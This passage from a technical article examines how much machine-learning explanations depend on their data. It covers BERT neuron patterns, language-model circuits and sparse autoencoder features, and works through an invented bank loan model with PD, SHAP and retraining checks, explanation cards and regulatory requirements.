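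| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten is poor evidence that a neuron stands for anything in particular.

On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. This average probably comes from only a few neurons. The 25 sets were split 5, 8, 6 and 6 between the collections, so at most five neurons could have had a set in all four.

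### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow slice of English. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's representations, with high accuracy. Second, BERT represents similar sentences similarly, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another found 1.6.

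The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions also filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% or 10%.

Some patterns held in all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, 23 to 30% of the neuron–word pairs had a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% had one in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce, because 1.7% is the chance of a steady trend in a single collection.

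Judging by the published figures, some trends also reversed between collections. For example, a word might become more common as a neuron's value rises in novels but rarer as the value rises in Quora questions, much as the PD curve changed direction between Datasets C and D. Among neuron–word pairs with a steady trend in both Wikipedia collections, only about 2% had opposite trends. For any other two collections, the share was between 13% and 20%.

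The researchers advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

### Finding circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that carries out one task. Researchers treat the model as a network of components joined by edges, which carry one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small, an early language model often used for this work, has 32,491 edges.

To find a circuit, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. For example, a model should complete "Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to" with "Tom". In the corrupted version, Tom gives the ball. The researchers run the model on the original prompt, replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how much the answer changes.

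Doing this for every edge is slow. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), which comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), estimates the effect instead:

score ≈ (corrupted value − original value) × average gradient

The method takes the gradient with respect to the value on the edge and averages it over several steps between the two prompts. It then combines the scores from all the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest scores, so the circuit depends on which prompts the researchers used.

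### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the explanation of a model depends on the dataset used to produce it. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. The models' three tasks were supplying a missing name, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

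The researchers changed the prompts in three ways. They resampled the original prompts with replacement, generated new prompts of the same kind, and reworded the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them).

| Task | Model | Resampled | New | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
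| Later year | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Missing name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Missing name | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Missing name | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The paper reports averages of 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but these don't all cover the same rows because it didn't reword the verb prompts. On the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.43 means they share about 60% of their edges. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of 30 edges from GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge, but it is a weak basis for a claim about any particular edge.

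Resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, which is odd because a resampled dataset should, in theory, vary about as much as a new one of the same size. The error rates on the missing-name task are also odd. Llama's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of the resampled prompts but only 15% of the new ones. The original prompts came from an existing dataset and the new ones from a generator, so the two sets may have differed in more than the sampling. The 0.43 may therefore overstate the effect of resampling.

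A circuit that disagrees with the model on 66% of prompts doesn't explain the model, even if it is stable. The instruction-trained Llama's circuits for the original missing-name prompts also had only 3 to 12 edges, depending on the settings, and replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the index to 0.75. But a low error didn't guarantee stability. The two Llama models' circuits for the later-year task were wrong on only 21% of the resampled prompts, yet their overlaps were 0.42 and 0.33.

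Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their prompts and report how much the resulting circuits overlap and vary in error. They also recommend justifying the method's settings and adding noise to the prompts' internal representations as a stress test. They suggest describing a range of possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one. When they varied the data and settings together for GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only 94 appeared in 30% or more.

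### Keeping only the stable parts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) check for sensitivity to the dataset during the circuit search. They delete each example with a fixed probability, run the circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the components the method selects in nearly every run.

On three tasks with GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits while using 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers tuned the settings for each task and reported the results from the best settings.

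The method also comes with a guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting an example and τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear, the guarantee covers up to r added, removed or replaced examples, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

When p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, r is only 1. Covering 59 changes with the same τ requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

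The formula guarantees only that a majority of runs would still select each kept component after a small change to the dataset. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the decision about each one would stay the same. Suppose the method selects an edge unless one particular bad prompt is present. The edge appears in every run on the original data. If someone adds the bad prompt, the edge appears only in the 60% of runs that delete that prompt. This is below the required 95%, so the edge is no longer kept.

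### Whether a circuit should depend on its prompts

Some dependence on the prompts is intended. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the best-known circuit for the missing-name task is meant for prompts built from 15 sentence templates. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as an average over the task's data distribution. A circuit for other prompts therefore explains something different, just as a SHAP value does when a loan applicant is compared with a different group.

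*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats the change in a circuit between parts of a task as useful information about the model. An example would be a model that uses different circuits to add short and long numbers.

This defence works when the task changes but not when the prompts are resampled, because resampled prompts are meant to represent the same task. A better defence for resampling is that several circuits may be equally good. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it non-uniqueness when two different circuits both preserve nearly all of the model's performance on the same distribution of prompts. Neither circuit is then wrong, but a researcher who finds one can't call it *the* circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that a circuit should be relatively unique if it is complete, meaning that it includes everything the model uses for the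 task.

Circuits can also be less specific to their task than this defence assumes. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, found one circuit from prompts that relied on stereotypes and another from prompts that relied on pronouns. On the pronoun prompts, the stereotype circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than the pronoun circuit. Researchers therefore need to test whether a circuit is specific to its task. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) does this by disabling the circuit and measuring the effect on the model's performance on other tasks.

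### Sparse autoencoders trained on less text

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers call these directions "features" (a different sense from the columns of a table) and hope they are easier to interpret than neurons.

Autoencoders learn different features even when trained on the same text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them.

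Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training text. They trained two types of autoencoder, BatchTopK and ReLU, on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. They paired each autoencoder's features one to one with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million activations. They counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference feature.

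| Training activations | Features shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Features shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The usual measure of quality hardly changed. For one ReLU autoencoder, the score for preserving the language model's predictions was 0.993 with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million. As with the retrained neural networks, explanations could differ even when performance was similar. In one moderately similar pair of features, the small autoencoder's feature responded to medical topics and the other to mathematics and code.

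It is hard to say how much of this comes from the text. The comparison doesn't include a second autoencoder trained on 500 million activations, and two such autoencoders might also share only a minority of their features. The paper also says that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation was used once. The two statements can't both be true, because with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. The autoencoders given fewer activations may have had less training.

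The results depended on which activations were chosen as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. This method gave features that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but its autoencoders generally preserved the language model's predictions less well.

### Descriptions of the same features from different text

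Even with a fixed autoencoder, the features need descriptions, and writing them repeats the BERT procedure on a larger scale. One language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's score.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this for about 250 features from each of two language models. They used four collections of text: the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. Across the four collections, reliability was between 0.02 and 0.41, depending on the language model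 and the type of score. On one type of score, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random lists would.

Some disagreement between datasets is legitimate, because a feature that responds to code should score differently on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain why two collections of web text disagree, but sampling noise might, because reliability was just as poor (−0.08 to 0.35) when the researchers only drew new example passages from the Pile.

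However, the redrawing test probably exaggerates the noise. For the smaller language model, the average of one score over roughly 240 features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five draws. Choosing different examples for each feature should move this average by only about 0.02, so something that affected all the features at once, such as the passages used for scoring, must have changed too.

The descriptions are better evidence that the collection matters. For the smaller model, two descriptions of the same feature had an average similarity of 0.94 when one was a paraphrase of the other, 0.89 when the examples came from different draws, and 0.84 when they came from different collections. Changing the collection changed the descriptions slightly more than redrawing the examples did.

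### How far the comparison with tables goes

The BERT and heart-disease results have the same basic cause. In both cases, researchers ran a fixed model on a sample and treated a pattern in the results as a fact about the model.

When two tables match histogram by histogram, as Datasets C and D do, an analyst can show that the explanation changed anyway. Text has no agreed set of features to compare, though two collections could match in word frequencies, sentence lengths or topics. The BERT collections were clearly different, since a simple classifier could tell them apart. They are more like the different reference groups for the goalkeeper than like Datasets C and D.

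A PD value is an average, so it stabilizes as the analyst adds rows, but a list of the ten highest-scoring sentences keeps changing. If a researcher doubles a collection by adding similar sentences, about five of the top ten will be new, and with ten times as much text, about nine will be. The top sentences also become more extreme, and may be less and less typical of what the neuron responds to.

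The average score of an edge in a circuit estimates a definite quantity, and more prompts make the estimate more accurate. But the circuit includes only the edges with the largest scores, so edges near the cut-off can enter or leave it when the prompts change, just as features with nearly equal SHAP values can swap ranks.

It isn't clear that sparse autoencoders have a single best set of features to learn. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on a random part of the data eventually gives the same features as training on all of it, but only if there is a single best set and training finds it. Paulo and Belrose found differences between autoencoders trained with different random seeds, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails in practice.

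## What to check before relying on an explanation

A single explanation doesn't show whether another reasonable dataset would have given a different one. The procedure below tests for that. Each step describes a result that means the analyst should not use the explanation as it stands and has to correct the data or narrow the claim before going on.

| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question and choose reference data to fit it | Nobody can say whom the explanation is about or compares a case with |
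| 2. Record those data with the explanation | A colleague can't reproduce the explanation from the record |
| 3. Compare joint distributions as well as histograms | The explanation comes from other data, and the difference is large enough to reverse it |
| 4. Plot individual curves beside the average | Many curves go against the average |
| 5. Recalculate with fresh samples, on training and test rows, and within subgroups | The conclusion changes in a group it will apply to, or between samples |
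| 6. Retrain on resampled data, if the claim goes beyond this fitted model | Too many retrained models contradict the claim |
| 7. Report a range and the share of runs that support the conclusion | The range includes the opposite conclusion |
| 8. If results differ, find the responsible rows | Those rows contain errors |

All the steps use the same invented example. A bank's model predicts each applicant's risk of default. On the 10,000 past applicants in the training set, the partial dependence (PD) value is 1.5 percentage points higher for a five-year loan than for a three-year loan. The bank drafts a sentence for its staff: "Longer loans raise the predicted risk."

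### Choosing and recording the data

The bank wants to use this sentence when it decides which loans to offer this year, so the reference data should be this year's 4,000 applicants.

Woźnica and colleagues advise auditors to specify exactly which data an explanation should use. They suggest the training data, because it is explicitly linked to the model. This makes sense for auditing what the model learned, and it prevents a developer from picking rows that make the model look good. But it doesn't suit the bank's question, because the applicants may have changed since training.

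The record should identify the model version, the explanation method and its settings, and the exact reference rows, including any filters and weights. A checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, lets an auditor confirm that the rows are the same. Since a random seed may not control every random choice in the SHAP software, the bank should also keep the results of each run.

### Comparing the datasets and plotting individual curves

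The histograms of past and current applicants match. In both datasets, 40% of applicants are self-employed and 40% have no savings. But 30% of past applicants were self-employed and had no savings, compared with 16% of current ones. The correlation between the two columns has fallen from 0.58 to zero.

The total variation distance (TV) between the datasets on these two columns is 0.28. Suppose that switching an applicant from a three-year to a five-year loan changes the predicted risk by between −3 and +12 points, depending only on these two columns. The average change can differ between the datasets by at most (12 + 3) × 0.28 = 4.2 points. A shift that large could turn a 1.5-point rise into a fall, so the bank can't assume the old result holds for this year's applicants.

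The average change is −0.6 points when recalculated on the right data. The draft sentence was true of past applicants but not of current ones, although the model hasn't changed.

In the individual (ICE) curves, the predicted risk rises by 12 points for every self-employed applicant without savings and falls by 3 points for everyone else. The first group shrinks from 30% of the old data to 16% of the new, so the average change goes from 0.30 × 12 − 0.70 × 3 = 1.5 points to 0.16 × 12 − 0.84 × 3 = −0.6 points. Since the predicted risk rises for 16% of applicants in the new data while the average falls, the bank should describe the two groups separately. It may still need the average to estimate its total risk.

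### Recalculating on other rows

Drawing fresh samples shows whether the reference data contain enough rows. If the bank had used random samples of 100 current applicants, about 11% of the samples would have shown the average risk rising. With samples of 1,000 applicants, almost none would have. The two group results would be the same in every sample, because the model in this example treats everyone within a group alike.

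Woźnica and colleagues also recommend checking PD and ALE curves on several datasets, such as the training and test sets. A large gap between the training and test curves may indicate overfitting. Here the curves rise by similar amounts, 1.5 points on the training set and 1.35 on the old test set, but both figures are wrong for this year's applicants. Both sets describe past applicants, so their agreement is little evidence that the curves hold for anyone else.

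Looking at subgroups can reveal a problem that neither check finds. Suppose 28% of current applicants under 30 are self-employed without savings. Their average predicted risk rises by 15 × 0.28 − 3 = 1.2 points, although it falls for applicants as a whole. A branch that lends mainly to young people would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall average.

### Retraining when the claim is broader

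If the bank only wants to describe the model it uses now, it can skip retraining. It needs to retrain if it wants to say how loan length relates to default in general, or what next year's model will do, because equally accurate models can rely on different features, as the earlier retraining results showed.

The bank trains 50 models on bootstrap samples of its past loans and explains each model using the same 4,000 current applicants, so that only the model changes.

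| Group | Current model | Middle 90% of retrained models | Models that agree on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed without savings | +12 points | +3 to +18 | 47 of 50 |
| Everyone else | −3 points | −6 to +4 | 31 of 50 |

The first result is fairly dependable. The second describes the current model, but the data barely support it as a general pattern. A share of 31 out of 50 runs is compatible with a true share from about 48% to 74%, so the two directions could be almost equally likely.

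Even if all 50 retrained models gave the same explanation, that would not show that shorter loans prevent defaults. People who choose long loans may differ from other borrowers in ways the bank doesn't record, and retraining uses the same incomplete records.

### Reporting a range

Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting one SHAP run as the explanation. They recommend reporting the spread over several runs, using measures that detect changes in rank, and comparing that spread with a random baseline. For a rejected applicant, the explanation could state how often each feature ranked first or in the top three.

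The definition of explanation multiplicity lets the user decide how large a difference between two runs must be to count, and how often such differences must occur. The bank should set both thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it could choose a threshold that its preferred explanation passes.

Five runs are too few to establish that an explanation is stable, although they can reveal that it is unstable. Even if all five agree, the true share of agreeing runs could be as low as 55%, because at that share there is still about a 5% chance that all five would agree (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If 50 out of 50 agree, the lower limit rises to 94%.

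The bank's final wording might be: "For self-employed applicants without savings, our current model predicts a risk 12 points higher on a five-year loan than on a three-year loan. Of 50 retrained models, 47 also predicted a higher risk." The bank should say that the 3-point fall in predicted risk for everyone else applies only to the current model.

### Finding the responsible rows

For a PD curve from a fixed model, the bank can account for a difference exactly, because each row contributes its own change divided by the number of rows. The whole shift from +1.5 to −0.6 comes from the smaller share of self-employed applicants without savings.

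When models trained on two datasets rely on different features, the responsible rows are harder to find. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Draw bootstrap samples from each dataset and, for each sample, find the decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one.
2. Average each row's SHAP values over those trees.
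3. Train a logistic regression to tell from these averages which dataset a row came from.
4. Estimate how much the classifier's error would rise if it had been trained without each row, and list the rows with the largest effects.

A row that helps the classifier separate the datasets makes their feature importances differ, so removing such rows should bring the importances closer together. Anyone who implements the method themselves should check the sign of the influence score, because the paper's two formulas for it have opposite signs.

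Babbar and colleagues tried the method on the HELOC credit data, split by an external risk score. Among the 4,559 people with scores above 70, they flagged 50, or about 1%. Of these, 44 (88%) had defaulted, compared with 26% of the whole group. Yet they had long credit histories, and on average 99% of their accounts had never been delinquent. After the researchers removed them, several feature importances moved closer to those of the group with lower scores.

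An analyst can use the list to decide which records to check, but deleting these borrowers from a lender's data would be a mistake if their records are correct. Some borrowers with excellent histories do default, and a model should be able to learn that.

Readers also need to compare flagged rows with the rest of the dataset. In a test on census data, the method flagged 50 women, 24% of whom had high incomes, compared with 10% of all the women in the dataset. The paper describes the flagged women as highly educated but mostly not well paid, though their education and age set them apart much more clearly than low pay did.

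The method needs known outcomes in both datasets, so the bank can't apply it to this year's applicants, who haven't had time to default. It can instead compare 5,000 past loans from each of two years. Suppose the method flags 50 rows from the second year, and 41 of them came from one broker who handled only 200 loans that year. The broker's form didn't ask about savings, so the bank's system recorded the blanks as zero. The bank should correct all 200 of the broker's records, retrain its model and go back to step 3.

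Babbar and colleagues advise looking at only about the top 1% of rows, because the estimates are less reliable for rows with small effects. Removing more rows eventually stopped helping and sometimes made the importances less alike. Their lists became stable only once they included hundreds of trees.

### What to drop when time is short

In the study by Hwang and colleagues, running one configuration once took about 24 hours on a single GPU. The run covered 9,000 people, with 100 background rows and up to 1,024 sets of features for each person. Five runs took about five days.

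That is just under ten seconds per person per run. Explaining one rejected applicant 100 times would take about 16 minutes, and explaining 200 randomly chosen applicants five times each would take less than three hours. The checks take a long time mainly when someone runs them on everyone.

If the bank needs to save time, it should first drop the search for the rows responsible for a difference in results, since that search is only worth doing when results differ. It can skip retraining next, provided it also drops any claim about the world or future models. After that, it can explain fewer people. Replacing the background rows with K-Means centres is a worse way to save time, because reruns can then give the same inaccurate answer.

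The bank should keep steps 1 to 4. Stating the question and recording the data need almost no computation. Comparing loan lengths for all 4,000 applicants takes 8,000 model runs, fewer than a tenth of the number needed for one SHAP explanation at the study's settings. The same runs give the standard error of the PD estimate, so PD doesn't need repeated sampling.

### Explanation cards

The bank also has to tell people how far they can rely on an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions it supports and where those conclusions stop holding.

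One example for a loan applicant uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The applicant receives a card with advice to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision.

A similar card would help in the invented example. Suppose the bank rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and a self-employed applicant without savings has a predicted risk of 30% on a five-year loan. Choosing a three-year loan would reduce it to 18%. The card should include a warning that the shorter loan raises the predicted risk for people with savings.

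For SHAP, Günther and colleagues define a stability condition. The explanation of a case x₀ is locally stable in a region U around it if

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ

for every feature j and every case x in U, where εⱼ is the tolerance for that feature. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, so the prediction can't vary within the region by more than the sum of the tolerances.

A stable explanation is informative, meaning that it rules out some possible behaviour of the model, if the tolerances add up to less than f(x₀) or less than 1 − f(x₀). This has been proved for decision trees and continuous models with outputs between 0 and 1.

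This check is easy to pass. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 0.30, the tolerances only need to total less than 0.70. A total of 0.60 would still pass, even though similar applicants could have predicted risks anywhere from 0 to 0.90. The card should therefore state the tolerances and the size of the region, not just that the explanation passed.

The condition also concerns similar cases explained with the same reference data, so it doesn't test what happens when the reference data change. A bank could check both by repeating the calculation with each reference dataset that fits its question.

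Günther and colleagues give an example of a SHAP card for a doctor using a heart-disease model. For each feature, the card plots the SHAP values of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. An envelope around these points, based on the neighbours' ICE curves, shows how far the prediction could move if the feature changed. A wide envelope is a sign that the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of changing the feature. In one case, SHAP values rose with age among similar patients, but the model's prediction for the doctor's patient fell as age increased.

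"Similar" can cover a wide range of people here. The region on the example card, for instance, covers men aged 29 to 62. It is also not known whether the cards help people, because Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

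Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

An explanation that changes with each background sample would be hard to call meaningful, but this argument rests on the wording and doesn't provide a numerical test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing the detailed standards in October 2026, and a bank can't take a stability threshold from those standards until they appear.

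Financial supervisors have discussed the problem more directly. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers how regulators could deal with AI models that are hard to explain. The Bank for International Settlements published the paper on 8 September 2025, but the views are the authors' own, not official requirements. According to a trade-press summary, GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the limitations listed in the paper include large changes in explanations after small changes in the input, and explanations that don't hold for a broader dataset. Steps 3 and 5 test for the second limitation.

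A CDBF commentary on Swiss banking law says explainability is a decisive factor in meeting the expectations of FINMA, the financial regulator. It also lists instability as a limitation of SHAP and LIME.

In September 2025, the international standards organisation ISO published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification describing methods that organisations can use to meet different people's need for explanations (ISO, 2025). iTeh's outline of the specification, *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), includes methods for evaluating explanations.

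### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

The checks on samples and retrained models compare explanations with one another. Even if the explanations agree, they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the model does.

An explanation that depends on what a network has learned should change when noise overwrites much of that learning. Baniecki and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on six datasets. They added random noise to the weights, starting with the last layer and working backwards, and measured how much the explanations changed. They repeated this 20 times.

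When the model was severely damaged, partial dependence changed substantially, but in many cases accumulated local effects (ALE) changed much less. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that ALE often fails this test. An analyst who saw only a stable ALE curve might have trusted it, even though it hardly reflected the damage to the model.

The test shows that stability alone is poor evidence of faithfulness, but it doesn't prove that those ALE curves were wrong. ALE adds up the model's slopes, so if the damage raised every prediction by 0.2, the uncentred ALE curve would correctly stay the same while the PD curve rose by 0.2. Comparing the ALE curves with the damaged models' actual slopes would show whether the curves were wrong.

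A more direct check is to use the explanation to predict the model's output, then run the model and compare. The bank's average change of −0.6 points is stable in the sense that recalculating it on all 4,000 current applicants gives the same answer every time. But as a prediction for individual applicants, it is wrong by 12.6 points for the self-employed without savings and by 2.4 points for everyone else, an average error of about 4 points. Separate figures for these two groups, +12 and −3, predict the model's response exactly.
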